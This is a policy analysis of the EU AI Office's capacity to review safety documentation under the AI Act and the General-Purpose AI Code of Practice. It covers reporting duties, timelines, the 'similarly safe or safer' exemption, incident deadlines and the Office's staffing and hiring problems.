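# The EU AI Office's capacity to review safety documentation from providers of the most capable AI models

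## The EU rules for the most capable AI models and the office that enforces them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, finished products such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into such products. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a general-purpose AI model, and a customer-service chatbot that runs on it is an AI system.

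Since August 2025, companies that release the most capable of these models in the EU have had to assess and reduce the large-scale risks the models pose, and to document that work. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to compel them to hand over the evidence. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office does this work within the Commission.

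### Which models the rules cover

Under the legal definition reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be usable in many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

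"Significant generality" is hard to apply to an actual model, so the Commission's guidelines include a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. The rules may still exclude a narrow model above the threshold or cover a broad one below it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

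The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company need not be European, and it can offer the model through a download, a cloud service, a programming interface or its own app. Internal use also counts, unless the model is used only for processes that no outside customer depends on and that affect nobody's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from this exception. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute.

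A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model that the AI Act treats as capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market, and can spread through the products built on the model. The effect on the market can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model can enter the category in two ways.

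One way for a model to fall under these rules is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the guideline figure for general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above that line. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will (*Art. 52 AI Act*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Companies plan training runs in advance, so the notice may well be due before the model exists.

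A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones, even though it crossed the compute threshold. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses that threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider; otherwise they continue.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It can also designate a model that a provider should have notified it about but did not. It must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

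Compute is a convenient trigger because a company can calculate it in advance, but it is a rough guide to danger and becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Designation is meant to cover dangerous models below the compute threshold, but it works only if someone in Brussels notices them and can make the technical case. The Office's expertise therefore matters even before it receives the first safety document.

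### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
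- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the documentation duties in the first two points, unless the model carries systemic risk.

For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four more. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives them, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
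- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms the Commission is concerned about: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over an AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

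The second duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, but the definition excludes models still in research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an ongoing dispute over whether a provider breaks the law when an unreleased model does damage during internal tests.

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires providers to send the Office their risk assessments routinely. Article 53 requires them to provide technical documentation on request, and Article 55 requires them to report only serious incidents without being asked. Providers that regularly send the Office safety documents do so under the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

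### The Code of Practice

The two articles are brief, and their requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could mean anything from a two-page memo to a year of laboratory work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Independent experts wrote it, and more than 1,400 stakeholders took part in the process, according to Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It came out two months late because those stakeholders disagreed on substance.

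The Code has three chapters, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes measure by measure. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' machine-readable opt-outs from copying. Both are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, is for providers of systemic-risk models and corresponds to Article 55. A provider that signs it commits to writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it handles systemic risk, and to sending the AI Office a Model Report on each such model before release.

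That chapter lets each provider set the level of risk it will accept, although, as CSET pointed out, the provider must do so in advance and in measurable terms. Providers have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only under limited conditions. The AI Office may be the only reader of much of this material that has no stake in the company.

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies initially signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list has since shrunk, and in September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* showed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the Office's workload because, according to the Commission, only a small number of providers have models that the Safety and Security chapter covers.

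Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews, it argued that such rules hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and, according to TechInformed, called the rest "overreach". It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed also noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese developers. No large Chinese developer was on the list in September 2026 either. All these companies remain bound by the AI Act if they place models on the EU market. Except for xAI, however, they have not promised to send the Office a Framework and Model Reports.

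Commentators often misstate what a signature does in law. CSET, for instance, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies with the AI Act. The Act does not provide for that. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) contain nearly the same three rules:

- A provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.
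- Compliance with a European harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty in question.
- A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Following such a standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity, but following the Code does not. The July 2026 amendments kept this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows.

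A presumption of compliance would treat a provider as compliant from the start and require the Office to prove otherwise. Signatories of the Code have a weaker advantage. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory does not have to argue that the Code's methods are suitable, but it still has to have followed them. The Office has to read and check what the company sent to find out whether its tests were state of the art and its reasons for accepting a risk were good.

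Providers still have practical reasons to sign the Code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. If lighter scrutiny meant that nobody read a signatory's Model Report closely, signing would have much the same effect as the presumption of conformity that signatories do not get under the law.

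### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. For general-purpose models three later dates count.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It promised to work with signatories during that year and to treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. In an answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the Office had its full powers. Until then, the Office depended on what companies chose to provide.

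Those powers arrived on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All four of CSET's examples belong to this group. The extra time matters less because developers replace their leading models quickly. The three models that Marcelin gives as examples in March 2026, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3, all came out after the cut-off and had to comply from the start.

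### The AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency like the EU's medicines regulator. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and says that any reference to the Office means the Commission. The Commission set it up by a decision of January 2024 and presented its structure that May, as Eunews (2024) reported. It sits inside DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy. The Commission therefore decides on any fine on a provider, and the Office hires through the Commission's recruitment channels.

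Enforcement is only part of the AI Office's work. The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Four of the units deal with robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. The page puts the total headcount at more than 125, but this is a poor measure of how many people can read a Model Report.

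The other two units are involved in reviewing safety documents. The AI Safety unit assesses systemic-risk models. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles investigations, infringements and sanctions, according to *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*, a summary of the 2024 launch by the auditing firm BABL AI. In a July job call, the European Commission (2026) sought technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals for both units together. The mix makes sense because enforcement over a weak safety case requires a technical specialist to find the weakness and a lawyer to tie it to a duty in the Act.

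Since August 2026, the Office has also enforced the Act's transparency rules and bans for AI systems from the same company as the underlying model, and for those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Some of this work may take lawyers' time away from model review.

Outsiders can see little of the review itself. Articles 53 and 55 place what providers submit under the Act's confidentiality rules. Stanciuc reported that by 6 December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents, but had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Whether 36 people are enough for a serious review depends on how much material arrives, how hard it is to judge,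 who else can help, and how far documents alone can establish whether a model is safe.

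## What providers must send to the AI Office, and when

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies what signatories' documents must contain and when they are due. A signatory files its Framework, Model Reports and reports of any serious incidents, and keeps further records in case the AI Office asks for them.

### The Framework

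One Framework covers all of a company's systemic-risk models. It must always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company adds any others it identifies.

For each of the four, the company defines risk tiers, levels of danger based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company states which safeguards it would need at each tier and why it would then consider the risk acceptable. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

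METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary company. In it, a model reaches the cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The Code prescribes none of this, and METR warned that the safeguards might not be sufficient for their tiers. Another company could set the threshold at twenty hours, and the Office would have to judge whether its reasons were sound.

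The rest of the Framework is more administrative. It covers when the company runs lighter tests during development, who is responsible for which risk, whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions, and how the company updates the document.

The company must confirm its Framework, which means completing its internal approval, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the Framework.

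The company must reassess the Framework every 12 months after the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that the company will fail to follow it. The assessment covers whether the measures still suit the company's models, and where the company has broken its own rules and why. The company sends each updated Framework to the Office within five business days, with a version number, a date and a list of changes.

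The chapter does not require the company to send the assessment itself, so the Office sees the company's own list of its lapses only if the company volunteers it or the Office asks for it.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the company's case that a particular model is safe enough to release. It starts by describing the model's architecture, training and abilities, how people use it, and which versions the company offers. The company must also supply a model specification, which states the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The specification includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

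A specification can leave out behaviour that matters. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, suggests checking for this by comparing the specification with the company's advertising, its Framework and the evaluations in the report.

The company must then explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it left for testing errors and failing safeguards. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. The conditions are especially useful to a reviewer, who can watch for them after release.

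Most of the detailed requirements concern evidence. The company must provide all evaluation results that help to explain the model's systemic risks, and describe how it ran and scored each test. It must also describe how it drew out the model's full abilities, known as elicitation, so that the tests did not understate them. Where human scores exist, it must compare the model's results with them.

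Providers must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs with each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples may show that a test was broken or that the model refused to attempt it, but they are far too few to recalculate a score.

The report also describes the safeguards against misuse and their limitations, the attackers the company wants to keep out, and its security measures. The company outlines how it plans to develop the model further, and how its future models may differ, over the next six months.

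Independent outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are no riskier than an earlier model ("similarly safe or safer" in the chapter's wording). The second is for companies that searched early and found nobody qualified. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company attaches the evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It also explains why it chose those evaluators, or why it used none.

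Finally, the company must report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as an architecture that makes advanced abilities much cheaper to achieve, or written reasoning that is harder for humans to read. This information may also be relevant to other companies' models.

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. Any company may cover several models in one report if the models' risk assessments only make sense together.

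### Delivery at release, without approval

The provider must give the Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but it does not have to wait for a reply before doing so. The provider may redact only what national security laws require.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* clarified that the report was due at release, not before, because providers worried that submitting one might imply they needed approval to release a model. That draft still encouraged providers to send the report two weeks early, but the final chapter does not.

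A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, but this only has to include the justification for going ahead and the changes in the risk landscape. For about three weeks, the Office may have the company's conclusion without the full test results behind it, while customers are already using the model.

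A medicines regulator can withhold approval if it finds a gap in the evidence, but the AI Office will usually find gaps after a model's release, when fixing them may mean restricting a product that many people and businesses depend on. The longer a report goes unread, the longer those users are exposed to any problem a reviewer would have spotted.

The chapter sets no deadline for the Office to read a report or respond to it. A backlog would be hard to see from outside, because companies would keep releasing models whether or not the Office had read their reports.

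### Updates and the six-month rule

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for release has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- one of the conditions the company named in advance has come true;
- the model has gained abilities or tools, or people use it in a materially different way;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
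- new evidence or better testing methods cast doubt on the original assessment.

The company should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time". If it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new assessment and the update before customers get the changed version. The Office receives the updated report within five business days of its confirmation, so the report can arrive a few days after the change goes live.

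For its most capable models on the market, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A big upgrade would trigger an update anyway, so the rule mainly catches gradual change from small upgrades that might each seem too minor to report.

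### One model from notification to first update

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is planning its first systemic-risk model. It uses all the time the rules allow, and no public holidays affect its deadlines.

| Date | What the company does | What the Office has |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Plans a training run that will exceed 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| 25 January | Notifies the Commission, at the two-week limit | The notification |
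| 22 February | Confirms its Framework, four weeks after notifying | The notification |
| 1 March | Sends the Framework, five business days later | The notification and the Framework |
| 4 May | Gives outside evaluators access, leaving them 20 business days | The notification and the Framework |
| 1 June | Releases the model and sends the Model Report | The full report, or an interim one |
| 22 June | Sends the full report, if it sent only an interim one on 1 June | The full report |
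| 1 December | Sends the first six-month update, if the full report arrived on 1 June | The updated report |

The 20 business days for testing are a guide, since the chapter calls that period appropriate for most risks and methods. The December update assumes that the company made several minor changes to the model over the summer. If the company planned to release a stronger model before Christmas, it could skip the update and send the Office a Model Report on the new model instead.

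Between March and June, the Office knows that the model is coming and how the company manages risk in general, but it might not have seen any test results.

### The dispute over frequent reports

An earlier version of the Code would have given the Office more to read during those months. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have committed companies to assessing whether their Frameworks were adequate, including in an assessment specific to each model, due four weeks after notification. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected that companies would have to submit forecasts of a model's abilities, its possible risks and their plans for handling them, usually before training had finished. It argued that the result would be premature and misleading.

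The final chapter contains no such assessment. The objection has some merit, since forecasts made before training can be badly wrong. But without the assessment, the Office does not get an early account of the risks a company expects from a particular model, which it could have used to prepare questions and find the right experts.

The broader complaint was about frequency. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another industry paper in the register, called six-monthly assessments "not risk-based" and warned that they would divert safety engineers into producing "redundant documentation". It proposed that companies report changes to their Frameworks, and that they update Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risk. A third paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, said six-monthly reports would keep essential staff from core business.

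The final text addressed much of this complaint. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the second draft to 19 December 2024, about seven months before the final version.

| | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Framework good enough? | Assessment within four weeks of notification or every six months, whichever is sooner | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
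| Has the company followed it? | Assessment six months after each release | Part of the 12-month assessment |
| Does the Office receive the assessment? | Yes, the assessment of whether the Framework is good enough | No automatic delivery |
| Reassessing a released model | At least every six months | After material changes; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Numerical targets | Proposed, such as repeating all relevant tests for the highest risk tier every six months | None |

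Companies must still provide updates on their leading models every six months, even without a major shift in risk. Keeping the rule for these models seems sensible, because they can receive new tools and further training several times in that period. A company's general risk policy, by contrast, may barely change in half a year, so a fresh assessment could well repeat the old one.

### Models judged "similarly safe or safer"

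A company can avoid some of these duties by showing, separately for each risk, that its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The new model must not create a materially different route to harm, must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and must have no known differences likely to increase the risk materially. Negligible differences in scores and minor gains in ability that add no material risk do not count.

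The company must still send a Model Report with this justification, but it does not need outside evaluators for the risk in question. If the comparison holds for every identified risk, the company also does not have to make the six-month updates.

The company can choose one of its own models as the reference, or another company's if it has enough information about it. It must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable. The reference must also meet one of two conditions:

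- it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025;
- its developer completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable, and the Office received the Model Report.

The first condition lets a company compare a new model with an old one for which the Office has never received a Model Report. The second requires only that the Office has received the report, not that it has read or agreed with it. A weak assessment that nobody challenges can therefore become the basis for exempting later models. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped.

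### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and the Code sets deadlines for signatories to do so. The deadlines run from the day a signatory learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved, and they also apply when it has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
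| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's weights being stolen or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

In the initial report, the company gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also says what it has done or plans to do in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an updated report at least every four weeks. It must file the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

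A company that monitors its models badly may learn of an incident late and still meet every deadline. The chapter therefore requires companies to look for incidents, for example in media reports and research papers, and to tell users and business customers how to report them.

The industry paper on the third draft proposed making the reporting of near misses voluntary. Under the final text, a near miss needs no separate report, but the company must mention any pattern of near misses that may be connected to a serious incident. A near miss can also be a reason to update the Framework or the Model Report.

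### Records the Office has to request

Some of the most detailed material stays with the company until the Office asks for it. For at least 10 years after release, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety measures and, as far as they know, how it fits into finished products. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods, but they don't have to gather these last records in one place until the Office requests them.

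A reviewer who doubts a claim in a Model Report can therefore often get more detail from these records or the Article 53 documentation, but must first notice the problem and know what to ask for.

### What the public sees

Companies have to publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the assessment results and safeguards in broad terms, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its protections. The chapter sets no publication date. If a model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company need not publish a summary.

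The second draft went further by committing providers to publish their Frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions. It proposed a target of publishing the Model Reports within five days of release. The drafters had already softened this commitment after providers complained that publication was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The third draft then limited publication to cases where it was necessary.

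A summary in the final form need not include the sample outputs, the detailed test methods or the plans for the next six months. Outside researchers may be able to dispute a company's conclusions, but they will often lack the evidence to check them. The full report may also contain little detail, even if the summary is polished.

### What non-signatories must supply

Companies that have not signed the safety chapter, such as Meta, have no fixed timetable for Frameworks and Model Reports. In its FAQ on the Code, the European Commission says these companies will have to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the AI Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in the Code.

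The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about what they do. Reviewers can check a signatory's Model Report against a list of required contents. A non-signatory's submission may follow a different structure, so reviewers have to work out what is missing before they can ask for it.

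## The AI Office's own reviewers: numbers, skills and hiring

The people most likely to read a Model Report closely work in the AI Safety unit, which had around 40 staff in the second half of 2026. The AI Office as a whole had more than 140. It is often unclear whether published figures refer to the unit or the whole Office, and some include posts that the Commission had only planned.

### How many people work there

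In May 2024, the Commission said that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). By December the Office had about 85. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act a year earlier, but seemed to have spread its recruits across the whole Office, including teams for international coordination and AI for societal good.

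In May 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission was aiming for 140 full-time posts by the end of the year. That September, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described a plan to add 35 people by the end of the year, bringing the total to about 160. The Office probably fell short of that, since Commissioner Virkkunen gave its size as "more than 140" in June 2026.

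The AI Office's department also enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the Commission had a much larger staffing target for that work in 2025. Virkkunen (2025) said in *Answer for question E-001868/25* that the Commission wanted to reach 202 full-time posts by the end of the year, none of them for the AI Office. This was a reply to a European Parliament question about DSA staff, *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*.

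Two articles from the week before enforcement began give the most useful staff counts. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* covers the unit that evaluates advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a single count for the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit together. Risto Uuk (2026) cites a *New York Times* figure for September 2026 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The European Commission's hiring call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), describes the plans for 2027.

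| Date | Whole Office | People working on the AI Act or advanced models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | No figure | Kroet |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI Safety unit | Agence Europe |
| Late July 2026 | No figure | 36 in the unit that evaluates advanced models | The Next Web |
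| Late July 2026 | No figure | 71 in AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance together | Politis |
| September 2026 | No figure | About 40 in the AI Safety unit | Uuk |
| 2027 (planned) | No figure | About 40 more posts, mainly in the same two units | European Commission |

In May 2026, the European Commission was still giving the September 2025 total on its website.

None of these sources explains why the AI Safety unit had over 40 people in June and 36 a few weeks later. Some people may have left, or the larger figure may include trainees and experts on loan from national governments. A range of 36 to the low forties fits all three counts. If both July figures were counted the same way, the Regulation and Compliance unit had 35 people.

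### Where the new posts will go

Just before enforcement began, McNeil (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office to monitor AI companies.

This figure probably comes from the Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendments that became law in July 2026. In the financial statement attached to the proposal, the Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time staff. It expected to move 15 people from other work and hire 38.

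The Commission wanted the staff to oversee the AI systems assigned to the Office and to run a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test products before selling them. These new tasks did not include reading Model Reports.

The proposal may even have left fewer people for model review, because the Commission planned to move 15 people from other work and described existing staff as "fully allocated". The 15 were to be five officials, five contract staff with legal and procedural skills, three people for the sandbox and two for IT and administration.

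The Commission also wrote in late 2025 that current staff levels were sufficient only for the Office's current duties. Those duties already included supervising systemic-risk models, so the Commission implied that it had enough staff to supervise them.

Others disagreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites a Politico report that officials in the Office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis. According to The Next Web, five MEPs from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 to warn that the Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks.

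The roughly 40 posts in the July 2026 hiring call may be largely the same as the 38 in the proposal. Both sets are for temporary staff to enforce the AI Act, and the numbers are close. But the call also covers the AI Safety unit, and the first task listed for technology specialists is evaluating general-purpose models, so some of the new staff may read Model Reports after all. The Commission has not published anything linking the two figures, and adding them together could count the same jobs twice.

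If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 111. But the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel recruitment. It will also fill the posts over the course of 2027, so the Office had to begin enforcement with roughly the staff it had in July.

The 40 posts also cover four kinds of job, and the call does not say how many there will be of each:

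- technology specialists, who evaluate models and analyse possible breaches of the Act;
- legal officers, who investigate and give legal advice;
- operations specialists, who sort incoming messages, keep track of providers and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines;
- paralegals, who manage case files and do a preliminary review of documents.

An operations specialist could see that a Model Report was late, and a paralegal could see that it lacked a required part. These checks would save the technical staff time, but neither job requires the training to judge whether a company tested its model properly.

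### Why hiring was slow

Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found that recent job postings at the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures.

The Commission's budget estimates show the same limits. The financial statement in the Council of the European Union document allows €4.858 million in 2027 for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts, about €101,000 each. The whole proposal would cost €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. The Commission planned to take most of this from existing funds for digital technology. For comparison, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, put the Office's funding at €46.5 million.

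A larger budget would let the Office hire more people but would do little to raise individual salaries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to attract people from the private sector.

The hiring process is also slow. Under the July 2026 call, a candidate has to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and send a separate form to the department by 8 September. The department consults its list of applicants whenever a post becomes vacant and may invite the best matches to an interview. Candidates who have not yet passed EPSO's multiple-choice test must do so before they can start. The European Commission does not have to offer a job even to candidates who pass both the interview and the test. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum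 of six years.

Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had found other work while they waited.

The same department had similar trouble staffing its Digital Services Act team. It hired 51 people for the team in 2024, but the Commission admitted that recruitment "took longer than foreseen", Euronews reported. The team was looking for lawyers and policy officers as well as data scientists, which suggests that hiring procedures cause delays even when the job doesn't require rare AI expertise.

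Applicants under the July call must also be EU citizens, with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. The citizenship requirement rules out British, American and Canadian specialists without an EU passport, although many of the leading AI companies and research groups are in those countries.

According to Kroet, the Commission has pointed out that EU rules include an exception that lets institutions employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, if the service needs them. It said this after critics attacked its 2023 choice of an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president. The episode may have made the Commission reluctant to use the exception again, and it said it would prefer a European as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

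Hiring officials also face pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that a firm rule required this and thought officials more likely felt an unspoken political wish for a diverse staff. The Commission does track the balance, and a July 2026 vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), refers to a list of underrepresented member states. If officials give the list much weight, they may pass over a strong candidate from a country already well represented in the Commission.

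Few people have the right skills and want to live in Brussels. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small. Many of those people move to the United States for higher pay, or choose cities with more AI research and industry, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

The Commission could shorten its hiring procedures and use the citizenship exception more often, even if the number of available specialists doesn't grow. Pay is harder to change because the employment rules and salary scales apply to EU institutions in general.

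### The specialists it did recruit

Despite these obstacles, the Office found some strong technical staff. Its first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024. *The AI Office is hiring*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, described the job as overseeing how providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. After a second round that July, the Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office.

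Transformer named three of the AI Safety unit's recruits. Jan Brauner, the unit's first staff member, had been a researcher at the University of Oxford and RAND, an American research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs much the same kind of tests on advanced models as a Model Report describes.

In December 2024 the European Commission opened a separate call for legal and policy officers, with a deadline in mid-January. Recruits could join any of five units, only one of which was AI Safety. A hiring round for the Office can therefore add few or no people to the team that assesses models.

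Keeping specialists may be as difficult as finding them. At least two members of the Office left for the UK institute in 2025. Contracts like those in the July call are also limited to six years, so experienced reviewers eventually have to leave or find another kind of post. In a unit of about 40 people, one departure could remove much of the unit's knowledge of a particular risk.

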